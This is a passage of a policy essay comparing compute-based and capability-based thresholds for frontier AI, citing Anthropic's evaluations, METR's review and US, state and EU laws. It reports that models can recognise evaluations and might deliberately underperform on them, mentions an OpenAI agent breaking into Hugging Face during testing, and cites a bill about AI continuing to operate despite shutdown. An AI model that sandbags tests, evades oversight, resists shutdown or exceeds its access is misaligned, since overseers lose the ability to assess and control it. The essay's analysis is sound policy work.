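More effort doesn't fully solve the problem. Testers can fine-tune a model on a task, but at some point the training teaches the dangerous skill instead of revealing it, and Anthropic saw no clear boundary between the two. Testing a model without its safeguards can also understate its ability. On the first virology task, the finished Claude 4 models scored higher than the versions Anthropic had stripped of safeguards for testing.

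Some models can also recognise a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models transcripts from evaluations and from real use, and asked which were which. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the evaluation as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time. The figure was 92 per cent for the human comparison group and would be 50 per cent for random guessing.

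A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily fail it on purpose, but one that did could score below a threshold despite having the capability, and the testers might not notice. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic warned that models may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". A count of training operations doesn't have this weakness, because the model can't influence it.

### When the tests become too easy

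Tests also stop separating safe models from dangerous ones once every new model passes them. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic used a multiple-choice virology test on which experts averaged 22.1 per cent, and it had set the warning level at that average. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had already passed that level without Anthropic concluding that it needed ASL-3 safeguards, so beating the expert average did not reliably indicate that a model needed them. Anthropic declared the test saturated.

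The same thing happened with autonomy. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's autonomy tests. Anthropic concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than the company would like.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) shows how subjective these assessments had become. Anthropic's conclusion depended mainly on a survey of 16 of its employees. The crucial question was whether, within three months and with modest improvements to its tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. Five of the 16 at first chose a higher answer. After Anthropic contacted them, four agreed that the model fell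 short and one never directly answered.

METR criticised this method because even a unanimous "unlikely" could mean a risk of 1 per cent or 49 per cent. It also objected that employees could tell from the survey's title and wording that its purpose was to rule the threshold in or out, and that only those who gave worrying answers were asked follow-up questions. In its own trials, METR had found that developers are poor judges of how much AI affects their work.

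METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. It based that view partly on its own tests and partly on months of public use of Claude Opus 4.6 without any credible report of such automation. Evidence from public use is persuasive, but it does not exist before release, when a capability threshold is supposed to work.

### From a written plan to a finished experiment

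Even when a score is accurate, developers still have to estimate how much the model would help someone in practice. A good plan for making a pathogen is of limited use to someone who cannot keep cells alive in a dish. Anthropic wrote in the Claude Opus 4 system card that it was unsure how much this hands-on skill matters, and that it relied on a probabilistic model to estimate real risk from its trial results.

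The most direct evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial published in February 2026. In the trial, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic material. One group could use language models and the internet, while the other could use only the internet. Four of the 77 participants with language models (5.2 per cent) completed the core steps, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent).

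This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists. It is weaker evidence about small or moderate effects, because only nine people finished. By a standard approximation, the 95 per cent interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from about 0.2 to 2.8, so the models could have cut the success rate to a fifth or nearly tripled it. The top of that range is also the limit of what Anthropic considered acceptable in its planning trial. When the researchers pooled the separate tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

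The result may not hold for newer models. The participants worked in the laboratory in the summer of 2025, and by the time the results appeared, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. A later model might give better advice on the steps where novices failed, or it might run into the same limit if novices lack hands-on practice. Only another trial could show which, and its results would probably also arrive after the next generation of models. The trial is therefore more useful for correcting the assumptions behind quick tests than for classifying a particular model. If models score far above experts on written questions but novices who use them gain little in the laboratory, the written questions overstate the danger.

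### Checking a finding from outside

Outsiders can check a compute total from chip-hours, but to check a capability finding they need the model itself, preferably without its safeguards, as well as skilled testers, secure facilities and enough time to develop good methods. Some of the evidence also has to stay secret. Anthropic withholds certain thresholds and results from its tests of weapons-related capabilities because publishing them could help an attacker, and it shares its full assessment only with its outside testing partners. For nuclear weapons, the US National Nuclear Security Administration runs the tests and gives even Anthropic only high-level results.

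METR's reviews are the most developed attempt at outside checking so far. They began as a pilot, with METR reviewing a 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. Anthropic (2025) published that review alongside its own internal one. The 2026 review improved on self-assessment because METR received unpublished material, could question Anthropic's staff, and persuaded the company to correct its claim that none of the 16 survey participants believed the model met the threshold.

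The arrangement also had limits. Anthropic could veto publication, though it did not do so and removed nothing. The review took about seven weeks, from early March to late April, and concerned a model that was already on sale. METR mostly assessed Anthropic's reasoning and did not repeat its tests. Under the 2026 policy, outside review is required only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out important information. Anthropic's leadership and governing bodies decide whether both conditions hold. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request a review, and it must approve the choice of reviewers.

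Even a verified compute total would not have shown whether Claude Opus 4 helps a novice make a weapon. The planning trial addressed that question directly, but it had fewer than a dozen people in each group, and outsiders cannot see its grading scheme.

### Safeguards without proof

Supporters of capability thresholds can reply that a developer doesn't need to know exactly when a model crosses the line. It can act as soon as it is no longer confident that the model is below it. Uncertainty then leads to more protection, and a developer that tests badly has to be more careful. Developers did this with Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent. Anthropic added that adopting the safeguards early let it practise with them before they became essential.

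The ASL-3 safeguards were a moderate burden. Anthropic ran classifiers, smaller models that screen questions and answers for help with weapons, which required some extra computing and occasionally blocked legitimate users. It also protected the weights with more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave its systems. If the model was in fact harmless, these safeguards achieved little beyond giving Anthropic experience, but they seem worthwhile given even a small chance that the model could help someone start a pandemic.

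The precaution can also become permanent by default. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic still said it would "treat" the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons, and it kept the same ASL-3 protections. It concluded that the model could not help with novel ones. This caution protects users in the meantime, but it gives the company less reason to pay for the slow trials that would show whether the model can help with known weapons.

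A rule to apply the next level of safeguards when in doubt is harder to follow if those safeguards are very expensive or do not yet exist, because the company would have to stop instead. That gives it a strong incentive to conclude that the threshold has not been crossed, or to rewrite the rule.

### Why Anthropic restructured its policy

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it said it had found pre-set capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". In some cases models had clearly approached a threshold, but the company remained substantially unsure whether they had passed it. Its main example of this "zone of ambiguity" was biology. Its models now passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. It had also supported a long laboratory trial, which it did not name,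 and the results were still ambiguous.

The ambiguity also mattered politically. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would be a public event, with evidence strong enough to persuade other companies and governments to require safeguards too. Being unsure that a model was safe was enough reason for Anthropic to classify it as a precaution and change its own conduct, but the company admitted that this uncertainty made "a weak external case" for action by the whole industry.

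Anthropic named two further causes: governments had moved slowly and turned towards competitiveness and growth, and the safeguards it had outlined for higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. According to a RAND study it cited, security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

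Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. It kept the ASL-3 protections as its own commitment. For more dangerous abilities, it promised to delay development until it had a strong safety case, but only in certain circumstances, such as when it had a clear lead or when all its relevant competitors had strong safeguards.

Anthropic gained freedom from the change, so its explanations deserve some suspicion. But the conflicting results for Claude Opus 4 and METR's criticism of the staff survey independently support its complaint about ambiguity. That ambiguity doesn't by itself justify the weaker commitment to pause, because a developer that cannot tell whether its model is dangerous could also wait for better tests. Anthropic's main argument against waiting was one METR had made in 2023, that less cautious competitors might take the lead.

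## How can the two kinds of trigger be combined?

A law can use training compute to decide which developers must test a model, then use the test results to decide which safeguards the model needs. Many supporters of each kind of threshold accept this design, and California and the European Union have versions of it in force. Its main weakness is that nobody has to test a dangerous model that falls below the compute threshold. A US executive order of June 2026 avoids this problem by using only a capability test to select models, but the government keeps the test secret and participation is voluntary for developers.

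### A filter followed by a test

Heim and Koessler propose that more burdensome duties should depend on better measures of risk. Training compute is a crude measure, so it should trigger only fairly light, preliminary duties, such as notifying the regulator and testing the model. Capability tests are a better guide to risk, so they can justify more burdensome duties, such as delaying a release.

In their scheme, a compute threshold is meant to show regulators which potentially risky models are on the way and to make companies spend enough on understanding the risks.

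Heim and Koessler allow a few safeguards based on compute alone, provided the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary. Strong security during a large training run is an obvious candidate.

Other regulators already use a simple threshold to decide when a fuller assessment is needed. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level, and carries out a full ecological risk assessment only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess the systemic risks of their services. The user count is a workable starting point for regulators, though a platform with 44 million users may be just as harmful as one with 46 million.

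Most rules for AI would stay outside this scheme. Heim and Koessler want copyright and privacy rules to apply to every general-purpose model, and they want rules against hiring discrimination to depend on how an employer uses a system.

Koessler and colleagues add risk thresholds to compute and capability thresholds. They argue that the three have different functions, so a regulator does not have to choose between them. Risk estimates are too unreliable to decide individual releases, but a limit on acceptable risk can help a regulator or company decide where to set a capability threshold. US nuclear regulators use such limits in a similar way, to work out which safety measures are adequate.

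An example with invented numbers shows how. Suppose a regulator decides that a model may add at most 0.01 percentage points a year to the chance that somebody acquires a biological weapon. Analysts estimate that 100 people try each year and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of success, which makes the existing risk about 0.01 per cent a year. If a model multiplies each person's chance by k, the added risk is:

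100 × (k − 1) × 0.000001

The added risk reaches the limit of 0.0001 (0.01 per cent) when k is 2, so the capability threshold would be the ability to double an attacker's chance of success. If safeguards kept nine out of ten attackers from using the model, k could rise to 11 before the added risk reached the same limit.

The limit depends heavily on a guess about how many people will attempt an attack. If there were 1,000 attackers instead of 100, the limit would be a 10 per cent improvement in each attacker's chance of success, rather than a doubling. For this reason, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds but not determine them.

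### A model on each side of the line

Suppose a law requires developers to notify the regulator when they train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and to test whether the model helps novices make biological weapons. A company trains a model with 2 x 10^26 operations, and the tests show that it is useless to an attacker and needs no special safeguards. The capability tests have corrected the compute threshold's false positive, though the company had to pay for them and may have been delayed.

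Another company might use better methods and only 9 x 10^25 operations to train a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen. Even a perfect test would not catch this model, because it falls below the compute threshold and the law does not require anyone to test it. To find such a model, a regulator needs a lower compute threshold or another way to bring models under the law, such as the European Commission's power to designate them. Designation works only if somebody notices the danger, which may not happen until after release.

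A capability test can also fail to identify a dangerous model. Duties that apply to every model above the compute threshold, such as reporting incidents, still provide some protection because they do not depend on the test result.

The table follows 200 imaginary models through the process.

| | Dangerous models | Harmless models |
|---|---|---|
| All new models | 10 | 190 |
| Models above the compute threshold, which developers must test | 9 | 41 |
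| Models that fail the test and need safeguards | 8 | 10 |

The compute threshold saves developers from testing 150 models. Two dangerous models end up without safeguards, one because nobody tested it and the other because it passed the test. A lower compute threshold could catch only the untested model, and a better test only the one that passed. If the law required safeguards for every model above the compute threshold, 41 harmless models would need them instead of 10.

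This is a reason to set the compute threshold fairly low and keep the duties attached to it easy to meet, even though a low threshold covers more companies.

### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53*, signed in September 2025, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, the same general threshold as in the revoked federal order. The total includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model that it intends to take past that threshold.

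All frontier developers must publish a short report with each new frontier model, covering matters such as its intended uses and any restrictions. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Most of the other duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A large developer has to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things:

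- the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk
- the safeguards it applies on the basis of those assessments
- how it reviews the assessments and safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company
- how it uses outside evaluators

California therefore sets the compute threshold and leaves the capability thresholds to the developer. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. The law thus specifies which dangers developers should consider,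 but not how capable a model must be before it needs safeguards. A developer could set its thresholds very high, though outsiders could read them and object.

The law also requires a large developer to comply with its own framework and bars it from making materially false or misleading statements about doing so. The developer can still rewrite the framework, as Anthropic did in February 2026, but must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days.

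The law still leaves a gap for models below the threshold. A company's framework has to cover only its models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the law encourages but does not require incident reports for smaller models. The Legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that models "behind the frontier", or from smaller companies, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation may then be necessary.

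Regulators cannot close the gap themselves. An earlier draft would have let California's attorney general adjust which developers the law covers. According to a California Legislature analysis of the bill, lawmakers replaced that power with an annual report to the Legislature in which the Department of Technology recommends changes.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that bring it closer to California's law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the final act uses the same two thresholds as California's, 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue. Large developers must establish and publish safety protocols.

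The original version of New York's RAISE Act relied more on the cost of computing. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It also covered smaller models distilled from larger ones if the computing cost more than $5 million, according to an article on the legal news site JD Supra. At Jack Clark's 2024 estimate of training costs, $5 million buys about 5 to 7 x 10^24 operations, so the original act could have covered a distilled model trained with about a fifteenth of the compute that California requires. California's law has no explicit rule for distilled models, according to JD Supra. MultiState reports that New York's final version adopts California's definition of the models covered, which suggests that New York gave up its best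 protection against capable models below the compute threshold.

The amendments also changed the test for a large developer from compute spending to revenue, and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. But the state's Department of Financial Services received broad powers to make rules and enforce the act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

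Illinois's SB 315 is a third state law of this kind. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of a federal bill lists it with the California and New York laws as closely related frontier-safety statutes.

### The EU Code of Practice

The AI Act requires providers to evaluate models trained with more than 10^25 operations but does not specify how they must respond to a particular result. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 partly fills this gap for providers that sign its safety and security chapter.

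Under the Code, a provider defines tiers for each systemic risk, mainly by what a model can do. At least one tier must be above the model's current level, so the provider decides in advance what would count as more dangerous. The provider also describes the safeguards it expects to need at each tier. As in California, the provider writes its own capability thresholds.

The provider must also choose points during the model's life at which to run lighter tests. It can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development or other measures. A rule like Anthropic's old one, to test after every fourfold increase in compute, could meet this requirement, but the Code does not prescribe a number.

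The European design also handles dangerous models below the compute threshold better than California's does, because the Commission can designate them, whereas California's design depends on total compute alone.

### A secret test with no compute threshold

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 uses a classified test to identify "covered frontier models", without first filtering them by compute. Section 3 of the order, published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), limits the test to models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, decides which models qualify.

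A developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

The White House said it had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using the framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found no change in September, and added that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say whether a review took place. The public therefore does not know what the tests measure, what score makes a model "covered" or which models have reached that score.

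Sam Altman said that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra and called the process "productive". Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* relays a Politico report that, according to unnamed sources, the vetting would cover only top-tier products from US developers and exempt lower-cost AI software. If the report is accurate, officials do use a filter, but outsiders cannot check it.

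A capability test with no compute filter could catch a model that reaches dangerous abilities with little compute. Secrecy also makes it harder for a developer to train a model to score just below the threshold. Semafor's article defends the secrecy for a different reason. It argues that the framework's real use is to give the government a head start on new offensive and defensive cyber capabilities, which the government would want to keep private anyway.

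But a developer cannot tell from its own plans whether a model will qualify, and it does not have to ask if it expects an unwelcome answer. The test also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not become a covered frontier model.

*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes keeping the detailed tests classified but preceding them with a public screen based on compute or capability. US export controls have long worked this way. The government publishes technical limits, such as the length of encryption keys or the performance of computer hardware, so that companies know when they need to comply, but it keeps its assessment methods secret. De Mooy worries that a process without published criteria depends on officials' discretion. She points out that during the eight weeks officials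 spent developing the framework, an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days.

With a public compute screen, developers would know which models to submit. But the screen would again miss capable models below the threshold, unless the government could still ask to test them.

### Rules for companies instead of models

The revenue tests in California and New York apply to the company, not the model. In 2025, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed going further and regulating mainly at the company level, using a trigger such as a company's total spending on AI research and development.

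Such a trigger would have captured the growth in OpenAI's research spending in 2025, while a count of each model's training compute would probably have shown a fall from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Many precautions also apply to the whole company, including network security, protection for whistleblowers and control over AI agents that work on its internal systems. A company's accounts are also easier to audit than its models' capabilities.

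The main objection to a company-based trigger is that a company's size is a poor guide to the danger of its models. A small company can distil a capable model cheaply, and a large one may build only harmless products. A company-based trigger can therefore replace the compute filter, but not the capability tests that show which models need safeguards.

Revenue shows whether a company can afford to comply, while spending on AI development is a better indication of what it is trying to build. Suppose a start-up spends $2 billion of its investors' money in a year on a model trained with 5 x 10^26 operations, before it has sold anything. California would treat it as a frontier developer but not a large one, so it would not have to publish a framework or set capability thresholds, though a spending test would cover it.

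California's legislature seems to have accepted this gap to protect small companies. This protection makes sense for a start-up with little money, but much less sense for one that can spend billions on computing.

### Federal bills up to December 2026

Several proposals in Congress combine a test for the model with a test for the company. The table compares them with the state laws.

| Law or proposal | Test for the model | Test for the company |
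|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act (heavier duties) | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | More than 10^26 operations | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | More than 10^26 operations | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
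| AI Kill Switch Act | Training compute worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices | At least $500 million earned from the system in the previous year |
| Anthropic's draft bill | "Very large" models | More than $500 million a year from AI, or more than $1 billion a year spent on AI research |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House in July. Like California's law, it would let large developers choose their own capability thresholds, but the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for their frameworks. Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed independent organisation to assess whether their safeguards are adequate. The standard is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is a non-numerical form of risk threshold.

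The bill would also require an independent organisation that finds an "imminent catastrophic risk" from a model to refer the case to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, at first for up to 45 days. At least for the largest companies, these provisions would address the objection that developers judge their own models.

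Under the bill, the responsible official would have to take account of better algorithms, which are a reason to lower the compute threshold, but could only raise the threshold or leave it unchanged.

Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut down their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Its cost test has the same weakness as the one in California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047, because it would exempt larger and larger models as computing gets cheaper. The revenue test has a more serious problem, because a new system has no revenue from the previous year. The law would therefore not cover a successor in its first year unless it counted as the same system.

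Lieu's bill would also not have covered an incident that OpenAI disclosed two days before he introduced it, in which an AI agent broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill applies only to systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The agent used a model that OpenAI had not released.

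Anthropic has shared its draft privately with members of Congress. The draft avoids the gap for start-ups without revenue because a company can qualify through either revenue or research spending. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) takes the size test in the table from a framework that Anthropic published in June. Under the draft, the government could block a dangerous model only by asking a federal judge to halt it.

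The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, defines the systems it would ban by their capabilities. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), these capabilities include accelerating AI research, entering secured systems without authorisation and continuing to operate when a person tries to shut the system down. This definition targets the feared abilities directly, but regulators would need tests for each and a way to decide which models to test.

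None of these bills had become law by late November, and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act still had to settle how it would affect the states. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in the areas it covers, but according to a summary that Trahan published on 19 November, stricter state laws would stand. Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it was still unclear what form the party's AI legislation would take.
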